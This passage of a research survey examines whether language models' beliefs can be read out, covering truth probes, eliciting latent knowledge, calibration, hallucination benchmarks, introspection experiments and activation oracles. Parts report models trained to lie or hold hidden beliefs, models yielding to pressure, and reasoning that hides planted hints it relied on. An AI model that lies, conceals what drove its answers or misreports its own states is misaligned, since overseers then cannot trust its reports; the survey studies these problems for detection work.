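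Successful propagation is also hard to interpret if the training documents mention the consequences. A better experiment would leave the consequences out of the documents and vary how many independent grounds the model has for each one. The model's belief in a consequence should change with the implanted belief if it has no other support, but should often stay the same if it has strong support. Until researchers have tested a link this way, an extracted graph should mark it as a logical relation between two claims, not as a dependence in the model.

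## Internal signs of truth, confidence and ignorance

A record of a model's beliefs needs to show whether each item is true, doubtful or unknown according to the model, as well as how the items are linked. The first GPTKB lists "Agent 72", which looks invented, in the same form as Vannevar Bush. If models marked these differences internally, an extraction program could copy the mark along with each triple. Researchers have looked for such marks in activations, answer probabilities, and how readily models answer "I don't know".

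### Training a truth probe

To train a truth probe, researchers run labelled true and false statements through a model, record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, and fit a classifier. One of the simplest is the mass-mean probe, which uses the direction

θ = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements)

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average is (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0). The probe classifies a new statement at (2.5, 4) as true, because 2.5 is closer to 3 than to 1. The second number, which might represent the topic, doesn't affect the result.

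*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) applied this method to the Llama 2 models, using simple claims about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements on one topic formed separate clusters even before anyone trained a probe. Probes trained on one set of statements often worked on others, and changing the activations along the probe's direction made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Mass-mean probes were about as accurate as more elaborate ones, and their directions had more effect on the models' output.

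To find out which activations to study, Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token position and layer at a time. Copying activations at the city's name moved the answer towards "true", as expected. Copying them at the end of the statement did too, which suggests that the activations there already encoded whether the statement was true.

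A probe could also succeed by detecting likely text, because true statements are usually more likely than false ones. Negated sentences reverse this. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gave "France" the highest probability of any country. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between probability and truth was −0.89. A direction that separates true from false statements in both affirmative and negated sentences therefore can't just represent probability.

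### Finding truth without labels

Labels limit researchers to questions that people can answer. Collin Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), replaced them with a rule of logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes each question out twice, once with the answer "yes" (x) and once with "no" (not x). Exactly one of the two is true, so a probe that reads the probability of truth should satisfy

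p(x) + p(not x) = 1

The method looks for a direction that makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

[p(x) + p(not x) − 1]² + [min(p(x), p(not x))]²

The first term penalises inconsistency. The second is needed because a probe that always outputs 0.5 would be perfectly consistent. That probe has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while one that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

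Before training, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "yes" versions from the activation of each "yes" version, and do the same for "no". Otherwise the probe could meet both conditions by detecting which word is present. Across six models, the probes were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a consistent probe stays equally consistent when the ends are swapped.

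*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that a probe can get a perfect score on this test by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version of every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for all other questions. Each pair of outputs would add up to 1, and every output would be exactly 0 or 1, but the outputs would contain no information about truth.

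This could also happen in practice. When the researchers added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each prompt, the method often found the direction for that word. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the subtraction step removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. The paper sorts the pairs into clusters and adjusts each cluster separately, which reduces the effect of irrelevant words but can't separate what a model knows from what it represents someone else as knowing.

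### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested contrast-consistent search and an earlier supervised probe on LLaMA 30B and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Later studies have tried to explain why probes fail on negated sentences.

A simple model proposed by Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler in 2024 explains how this can happen. They describe the activations for a statement as

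average + τg + τsq

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g represents truth in general, while q represents a signal that reverses when the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on ordinary statements can't separate the two and learns the direction g + q. For a negated statement, its reading is

τ(g − q) · (g + q) = τ(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²)

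If g is longer than q, the reading has the right sign. If they are equally long, the probe does no better than chance, and if q is longer, it labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three situations in a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the reversing signal explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general signal only about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general signal was the stronger of the two. The paper measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means that every pair is ranked the wrong way round. At layers 4 to 10, probes trained on ordinary statements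 scored close to 0 on negated ones, but from the middle layers on they worked well.

Whether probes generalize to negated statements also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, worked on four for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and worked on all six for the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the weaker models rather than the probes. That may be partly right, but they counted any score above 0.5 as a success and used only one layer per model. Some of the failures could come from probing a layer before the one where the general signal becomes dominant.

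Bao and colleagues also checked whether a probe could create a truth direction by itself. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with the trained weights, so training must have produced the information. The negation objection therefore shows only that a high score on ordinary sentences is poor evidence of having found a representation of truth, not that models lack one.

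### One direction or many

Poulis and colleagues then made the statements harder to check. Probes trained on single facts also worked on pairs of facts joined by "and". They did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, whereas one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Multi-step arithmetic caused similar failures.

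These failures may be due more to the models than to truth directions, because a model can't mark a statement as true if it hasn't computed whether it is. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the study didn't test whether they could answer the counting questions.

The effect of instructions is harder to explain away. When the prompt began with "Is the following correct?", the truth direction for simple facts was almost perpendicular to the direction found without that question. With the question, probes trained on one-step arithmetic separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly. The model may represent correctness more uniformly when asked to judge it, which would make it harder to read what a model believes while it is doing something else.

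Changes that don't affect a statement's meaning can also weaken a probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that true and false statements became less separated in the model's representations after superficial changes to how the statements were presented, even when the model usually answered correctly. These representations do poorly on the condition of uniformity, which requires a tag to mean the same thing everywhere.

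*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) may reconcile these results. It found that a model can have a general truth direction along with separate directions for particular kinds of truth. The general direction was good for detection, but the specific ones were better at changing the model's behaviour. One possible reason is that the general direction is only a mixture of specific ones, and it is the specific ones that affect behaviour. If so, an auditor could use the general direction to detect which statements a model represents as true, but would be wrong to assume that the model uses that direction to produce its answers.

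A model trained only to predict text may develop such directions because they help it predict. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict whether the next statement would be true. Experiments on ordinary language models fitted this pattern.

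This explanation also makes it less certain what the direction represents. In the toy model, the separation is useful because it indicates what kind of text the model is processing. A large model could use a similar direction to represent that a text's author is reliable, instead of its own belief.

### What the model believes or what a person would say

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a general form of this difficulty, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal prediction includes the theft, but the video looks normal.

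The owners train a second program, called a reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" People provide the training answers by watching videos. The reporter could learn either to translate the information in that state or to predict what someone watching the video would say. If people judged every training example correctly, both kinds of reporter would get perfect training scores, but only the first would report a theft that the video doesn't show.

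A truth probe has the same problem, because a probe for human opinion would score just as well on settled questions such as whether Tokyo is in Japan. The two can be distinguished only on questions where the model encodes the correct answer and the labeller doesn't know it, and the labels for those questions are wrong.

Contrast-consistent search doesn't use labels, but it can still find human opinion instead of truth, because opinions can be consistent too. In another experiment in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, the prompts contained reviews and the opinion of a person called Alice. The method often found a direction for Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

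Researchers can build test cases where they know more than the imaginary labeller. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes, for example in arithmetic, whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. It then trained probes on prompts with the name "Alice", where the models answered truthfully, and tested them on the "Bob" prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. In these models, the activations still contained the right answer when the output was wrong.

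However, the mistakes were simple, and the researchers had added them to models that could already answer correctly. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) ran a more demanding test on 13 reasoning models trained to hold hidden beliefs that appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. Across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, four lie detectors had worked better on more capable models when the models were simply prompted to lie. On the 13 trained models, all the detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with an average accuracy of 82% over lies and honest answers. The comparison favours this detector, because Cooney selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

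Even a probe that always found the truth would leave open whether the model knows or believes what it stores. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that people can learn about the world from information stored in a model, even if the model doesn't know or believe it.

### Calibration

A status of "true" or "false" is too crude for many facts. A graded status is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Here are made-up results for 200 answers:

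| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 5 points |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |

This model is well calibrated when it is unsure and overconfident when it is nearly certain. A common summary, the expected calibration error, weights each gap by the number of answers:

(40 × 0 + 60 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.20) ÷ 200 = 0.115

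Perfect calibration gives an error of 0, but a good measure of confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The model got 129 of the 200 answers right, so its error would be 0 if it gave every answer a confidence of 64.5%, but those scores would be useless for deciding which triples to keep.

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found early evidence of both properties in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters in three ways:

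- On multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the probabilities that large models gave to the options were close to calibrated.
- After a model had proposed an answer, they asked it whether that answer was true. The probability of "true" helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and worked better when the prompt also showed other answers the model had produced.
- They trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would get it right. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of questions, though they were less well calibrated there, and they rose when the prompt included a relevant document.

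The last result is the most relevant for extraction because it suggests that, before it produces any output, a model has information about whether it can answer, although it may not normally use that information.

Training a model to be a helpful assistant can damage its calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's expected calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions was 0.007 before this training and 0.074 after. The model's output probabilities became less accurate, but it may have kept the underlying information, which a probe can sometimes recover. Bao and colleagues found that truth probes trained on simple statements were calibrated on some question-answering tasks, and they used the probes to filter out unreliable answers.

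### Known and unknown names

Gemma 2 models also have internal features that indicate whether they can recall facts about an entity. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues gave the models the names of real athletes, films, cities and songs. They sorted the names by whether the model could recall facts about them, then used sparse autoencoders to compare the activations. Some features were active for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it could not. The most general features separated the two groups for all four kinds of entity.

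Strengthening an unknown-entity feature also made the model refuse to answer questions about people it recognised. Strengthening a known-entity feature made it invent facts about people it did not recognise. The autoencoders were trained on models that had had no assistant training, yet their features controlled refusals in the assistant version. This suggests that assistant training taught the model to refuse by using a signal that was already there.

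In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write.

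Such features would help a crawl like GPTKB detect invented subjects before collecting triples about them. They would help much less with false triples about well-known people, because they indicate whether the model recognises the subject, not whether it has learned the particular fact.

### What guessing reveals

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a test of how often models guess. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, models answer factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and can decline. The "hallucination rate" is

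incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is therefore the share of errors among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its rate is 50%. A model that gets 90 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5 has the same rate, although it makes a quarter as many errors. The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

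The table shows results from autumn 2026. The October figures for Opus and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Values marked "about" are calculated from the other published figures.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
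| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | about 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

GPT-6 Astra also had a rate of 50% in October. Its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59% and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra got more questions right than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, but both models guessed on more than half of the questions they did not get right.

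A year earlier, too, more accurate models did not always guess less. When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. Those scores aren't directly comparable with the new ones, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or public and added others in October.

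A high rate doesn't show that a model lacks internal uncertainty. A student who is unsure will still guess in an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers, and many of the tests used to train and compare models have no such penalty. Even the net score rewards some guessing. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering changes its score on average by

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive whenever p is above 0.5. A perfectly calibrated model maximising its net score would answer every question on which it was 60% sure. It would get 40% of those wrong, and each error would count as a hallucination.

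Gemini 4 Carbon's results are a further hint that the rate depends on more than stored knowledge. Its rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, although the weights were presumably the same. More reasoning may have given the model more candidate answers, or made it more likely to commit to one. To tell whether a guessing model is internally uncertain, researchers could test whether a probe or the model's answer probabilities separate its wrong answers from its right ones. If they do, the model has a sign of ignorance that doesn't stop it from answering.

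### Do the probabilities fit together?

Calibration compares confidence with the facts, while coherence compares a model's answers with one another. Probability theory requires, for example, that "rain and wind tomorrow" be no more likely than "rain tomorrow". It also requires that

P(A) + P(B and not A) = P(B) + P(A and not B)

because both sides equal the probability that at least one of A and B is true. Suppose a model gives rain 60%, wind 50%, wind without rain 20% and rain without wind 20%. The left side is 80% and the right side 70%, so no set of beliefs that obeys the rules could produce these answers.

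In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Tom Griffiths used equations like this one to test several models, including GPT-4. The models' stated probabilities were often incoherent, in ways that resembled people's. People have beliefs despite this, so incoherence alone can't show that models have none. But it does make any single stated probability a poor record of a belief, because a different but equivalent question could have produced another number.

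A coarser test is whether a model's answers are logically coherent. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) checked whether models that accepted a statement A and the rule "if A, then B" also accepted B. Larger models were somewhat more coherent, though according to the paper, question-answering gives only a narrow view of a model's beliefs.

Contrast-consistent search trains probes to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to about 1, so that sum isn't independent evidence that a probe is coherent. A test of coherence has to use rules that the probe wasn't trained to follow.

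Larger models also gave more consistent answers to neutral questions in the MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025. The benchmark uses several neutral prompts to elicit what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. The consistency makes it more reasonable to attribute beliefs to larger models, but they were not more honest under pressure. Consistent answers could also come from a well-learned standard reply, so they are stronger evidence of belief when the prompts differ in more than wording.

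*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) used a broader test, which inferred a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, from some of a model's outputs and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions were good for highly capable models and generally improved with capability. This supports using "belief" to describe what these models do, but the study doesn't identify anything in the activations that plays the role of that number.

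### Using the words "believe" and "know"

Models can also mishandle other people's beliefs. In *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave 24 models 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. In one task, a user states a belief and asks whether they hold it. If a user says they believe dolphins are fish and asks "Do I believe that dolphins are fish?", the correct answer is yes, even though dolphins are mammals.

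The models usually answered correctly when the belief was true but often failed when it was false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. They did much better when the belief belonged to someone else:

| | False belief of the user ("I believe") | False belief of a third person ("Mary believes") |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models | 62.6% | 95% |
| Older models | 52.5% | 79% |

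Suzgun and colleagues also conclude that most of the models lack a firm grasp of the rule that only true things can be known. An earlier version of the study, *Belief in the Machine* (2024), found that most models were worse at recognising false statements than true ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus were exceptions, and scored 96.8% and 94.4% on the false statements.

A simple lack of understanding is unlikely to explain the difference between "I" and "Mary", since the logic is the same in both cases. Assistant training probably encourages models to correct users' mistakes, and a model that answers "No, dolphins are mammals" may be responding to the error instead of the question. That is still a failure, for example when a doctor's assistant has to record what a patient believes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

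The benchmark tests how models use words for mental states, not whether they have those states. Toddlers have beliefs years before they can explain that someone else's belief is false. A program could also answer such questions correctly by following the rule that "knows" implies truth and "believes" does not, without storing any facts about the topics in the questions. An auditor therefore can't take a model's "I know" as a sign of high confidence, or its "I believe" as a sign of doubt, without checking that its choice of words varies with how often it is right.

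## Whether a model can describe its own knowledge

GPTKB needs millions of questions to map a model's knowledge. To find out what a person knows, most people would start by asking for an overview. If a model could accurately describe its own knowledge, including how firmly it holds each belief and why, it could do much of the extraction itself.

### ChatGPT's answers and GPT-4.1's facts

In their audit of GPT-4.1, Ghosh and colleagues also asked ChatGPT about its own knowledge and compared the answers with the triples:

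| Question | ChatGPT's answer | Triples from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| How many individual persons do you know? | none, strictly speaking, or "millions to billions" | 1.2 million |
| Do you know more males or more females? | more males | 1.16 females for every male |
| Do you know more about Chinese or Canadian entities? | probably Chinese | 3.29 Canadian entities for every Chinese one |

The reasons ChatGPT gave for the last two answers were that it draws on publicly available sources and that more has been written about China. Anyone could have given these reasons without examining the model.

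Ghosh and colleagues count both answers as false, but the table is weaker evidence for this than it appears. They don't identify the model behind ChatGPT's answers, so it may not have been GPT-4.1. The triples also state a gender for only about 22% of people. Among politicians with a stated gender, there are 3.12 women for every man, although most politicians are men, so GPT-4.1 probably mentions gender more often for women. ChatGPT could therefore be right that it knows more male politicians.

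The difference between Canada and China is much larger, but it comes from a single crawl in English, and a crawl in Chinese might have produced a very different ratio.

### Recall, inference and introspection

A model can arrive at a true description of itself in three ways:

- Recall: its training text contained the description. As Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out, a model can correctly call itself a transformer because it was trained to, without inspecting anything.
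- Inference: it reads its own output and draws a conclusion, as an outside observer could.
- Introspection: its report depends causally on the internal state it describes, by a route that does not pass through its output.

Introspection is valuable because it could give a model privileged access, a way of knowing its own states that others don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger. People know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from signs such as facial expressions.

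Inference can easily look like introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection, which requires only that a model's report of an internal state be accurate and causally linked to that state. In the paper's main example, Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, was high or low.

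Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Someone who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept can correctly report a fever, but not by introspection. Song and colleagues require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could apply using the same amount of computation or less.

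They also repeated the temperature test with four models, including GPT-4.1. The models nearly always said the temperature was "high" if they had been asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if they had been asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found signs of recall in how models describe their behaviour. They measured 12 models on nine tests, counting three models twice because they ran them with and without reasoning. One test recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, for each of many academic subjects. Blandfort and Pawar then compared several ways of predicting these rates. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction, and 0 means no relationship:

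| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

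Each model's description of itself fit AI assistants in general about as well as it fit that model. Larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A record of a model's past behaviour was more useful to an outside model (0.28) than to the model itself (0.19).

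Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text. They also say introspection might not help, because a model may represent a property of its next answer while it processes a question but does not represent how often it would do something across many situations. The same probably applies to ChatGPT's totals. Nothing suggests that a model counts all the people it could describe when someone asks whether it knows more men or women.

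### Predicting a single answer

There is better evidence that models can learn to predict individual answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about properties of the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked what the second character of its response would be.

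Llama 3.1 70B was trained on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o was trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

GPT-4o had seen the same kind of record of Llama's behaviour, so that record alone can't explain Llama's advantage. More examples hardly improved GPT-4o's predictions of Llama's behaviour. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it to predict its new behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

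Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, working out an answer internally and then reading off the property they were asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama also lost its advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user expressed doubt. Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

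In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise the alternative possibility that Llama predicts itself better than GPT-4o predicts it simply because Llama is more like itself than GPT-4o is. Identical twins might also predict each other's choices well without access to each other's thoughts.

To control for similarity, they tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". They measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave to the sentences:

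Δ = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model to judge the sentences. If a model can introspect, its judgements should match its own Δ better than they match the Δ of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. The judgements showed no such advantage, and their correlation with the model's own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, although both usually favoured the grammatical sentence. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, found no advantage either.

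This design rules out similarity as an explanation, but it also makes introspection hard to detect. If two models give nearly the same probabilities, an accurate report about one will also fit the other. However, the models showed no advantage over less similar models either, once the analysis controlled for similarity. The two studies are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. For extraction, the low correlation matters more than the comparison with twins, because it means that asking a model about its preferences and computing them from its probabilities can produce different records.

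In another experiment, Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models about their beliefs. They measured how strongly two competing answers showed in a model's activations, such as "Paris", which the model remembered as the capital of France, and "Rome", which the prompt supported. They sorted the strengths into three levels and had the model predict the level from examples. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that the models were right 42–54% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the initial vectors for just two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It was right 48–57% of the time, with no information about the conflict in the prompt. The models may have had access to their beliefs, but they could have done this well without it.

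### Injecting a concept

Researchers can test introspection more directly by creating the internal state that the model has to report. Lindsey describes experiments of this kind, which Anthropic first published in 2025. They work as follows:

1. Record the model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activations for the same request with other words. This gives a vector v for bread.
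2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the vector to the activations h at one layer while the model processes the question and answers it:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. To succeed, the model had to give a coherent answer, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions where the right answer was "no". In one failed trial, the researchers injected "ocean". The model denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

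The yes-or-no question is important because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" even if it has no awareness of its own state, but this tendency doesn't by itself lead it to answer "yes". Lindsey therefore takes a correct "yes" as indirect evidence that the model represents something about its own state, while acknowledging that the experiments do not identify such a representation.

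Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. They found that detecting an injection and naming the injected concept are largely separate abilities. At the best layers, Qwen detected 54% of the injections and Llama 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time. Neither reported an injection in a total of 80 trials without one. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but then often guess what it is.

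Some of the detections may not be genuine either. At many layers, the models were just as likely to report an injection when asked about a different model. Even in one setting where this problem was small, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects disturbances in its activations. Some features respond to the disturbances and suppress other features that produce the default answer "no". The model names the concept through largely different mechanisms in later layers. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, the ability first appeared when they trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones.

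Later training may also hide the ability. Removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that Qwen 32B's output probabilities often contained signs of an injection that the model denied in its written answers. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to a state.

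Singh and colleagues question what the models are detecting. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injections too. When the models could also choose "manipulated text", Llama did about as well as chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. These models may only detect that something is odd, not that someone has changed their activations.

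Naming the injected concept matters more for extracting knowledge than detecting the injection, but models name concepts less reliably than they detect injections. The experiments also test whether a model can report a concept that is active at that moment, so they provide little evidence about whether it can describe the facts stored in its weights.

### Explaining an answer

A full record of a model's beliefs would include its reasons for them. Models readily give reasons, but these may not describe how they reached their answers. The 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found features for declining to answer also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total, while another determined that the last digit had to be 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones,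 carried the 1 and added the tens.

The model had probably learned this explanation from texts that teach addition, and learned separately how to add. Its explanation would correctly describe a way to do the sum, but not the way the model did it.

Other models calculate in ways that most people would not describe if asked how they do arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices, much as one moves around a clock. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* reports that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February.

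The same could happen with reasons for beliefs. A model might explain that dolphins are mammals because they nurse their young, although it reached the answer by recalling the sentence "Dolphins are mammals". Researchers therefore still need to test by intervention whether the belief depends on the stated reason.

In the addition example, the model gave its explanation after the answer. Reasoning written before an answer can affect the answer, because the model reads that text as it continues. This reasoning can still leave out an important cause of the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints, but their reasoning mentioned them in only a minority of cases.

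Models can sometimes describe tendencies they acquired in training. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models could then describe their code as insecure. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that earlier training texts may already have linked this kind of code with descriptions of it as insecure. That explanation works less well for a 2025 experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models then reported the weights accurately, although no text could have indicated which weights to expect.

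Singh and colleagues note that these reports may come from stored knowledge about the model rather than from monitoring its decisions as they happen. Stored self-knowledge could be good enough for an auditor, as long as it is accurate and changes when the model's reasons change.

### Training another model to read the activations

Researchers can also train a language model, called an activation oracle, to describe another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains the usual method. The oracle is a further-trained copy of the model under study (the subject model). Researchers insert the subject model's activations at reserved positions in the oracle's prompt and add a question in ordinary language for the oracle to answer.

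Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They used about a million training examples, with activations from three depths of the subject model. Training took 10 hours of computing on one graphics processor for Qwen3 8B, and the equivalent of 90 hours on a more powerful one for Llama 3.3 70B. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes three kinds of training task:

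- answering questions in conversations about activations
- making yes-or-no classifications
- predicting the text before or after the point where the activations came from.

The prediction task needs no labels from people, because the text itself provides the answers.

Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles trained only on activations from the original subject model could recover information that later training had added to it, even when the input text did not contain that information.

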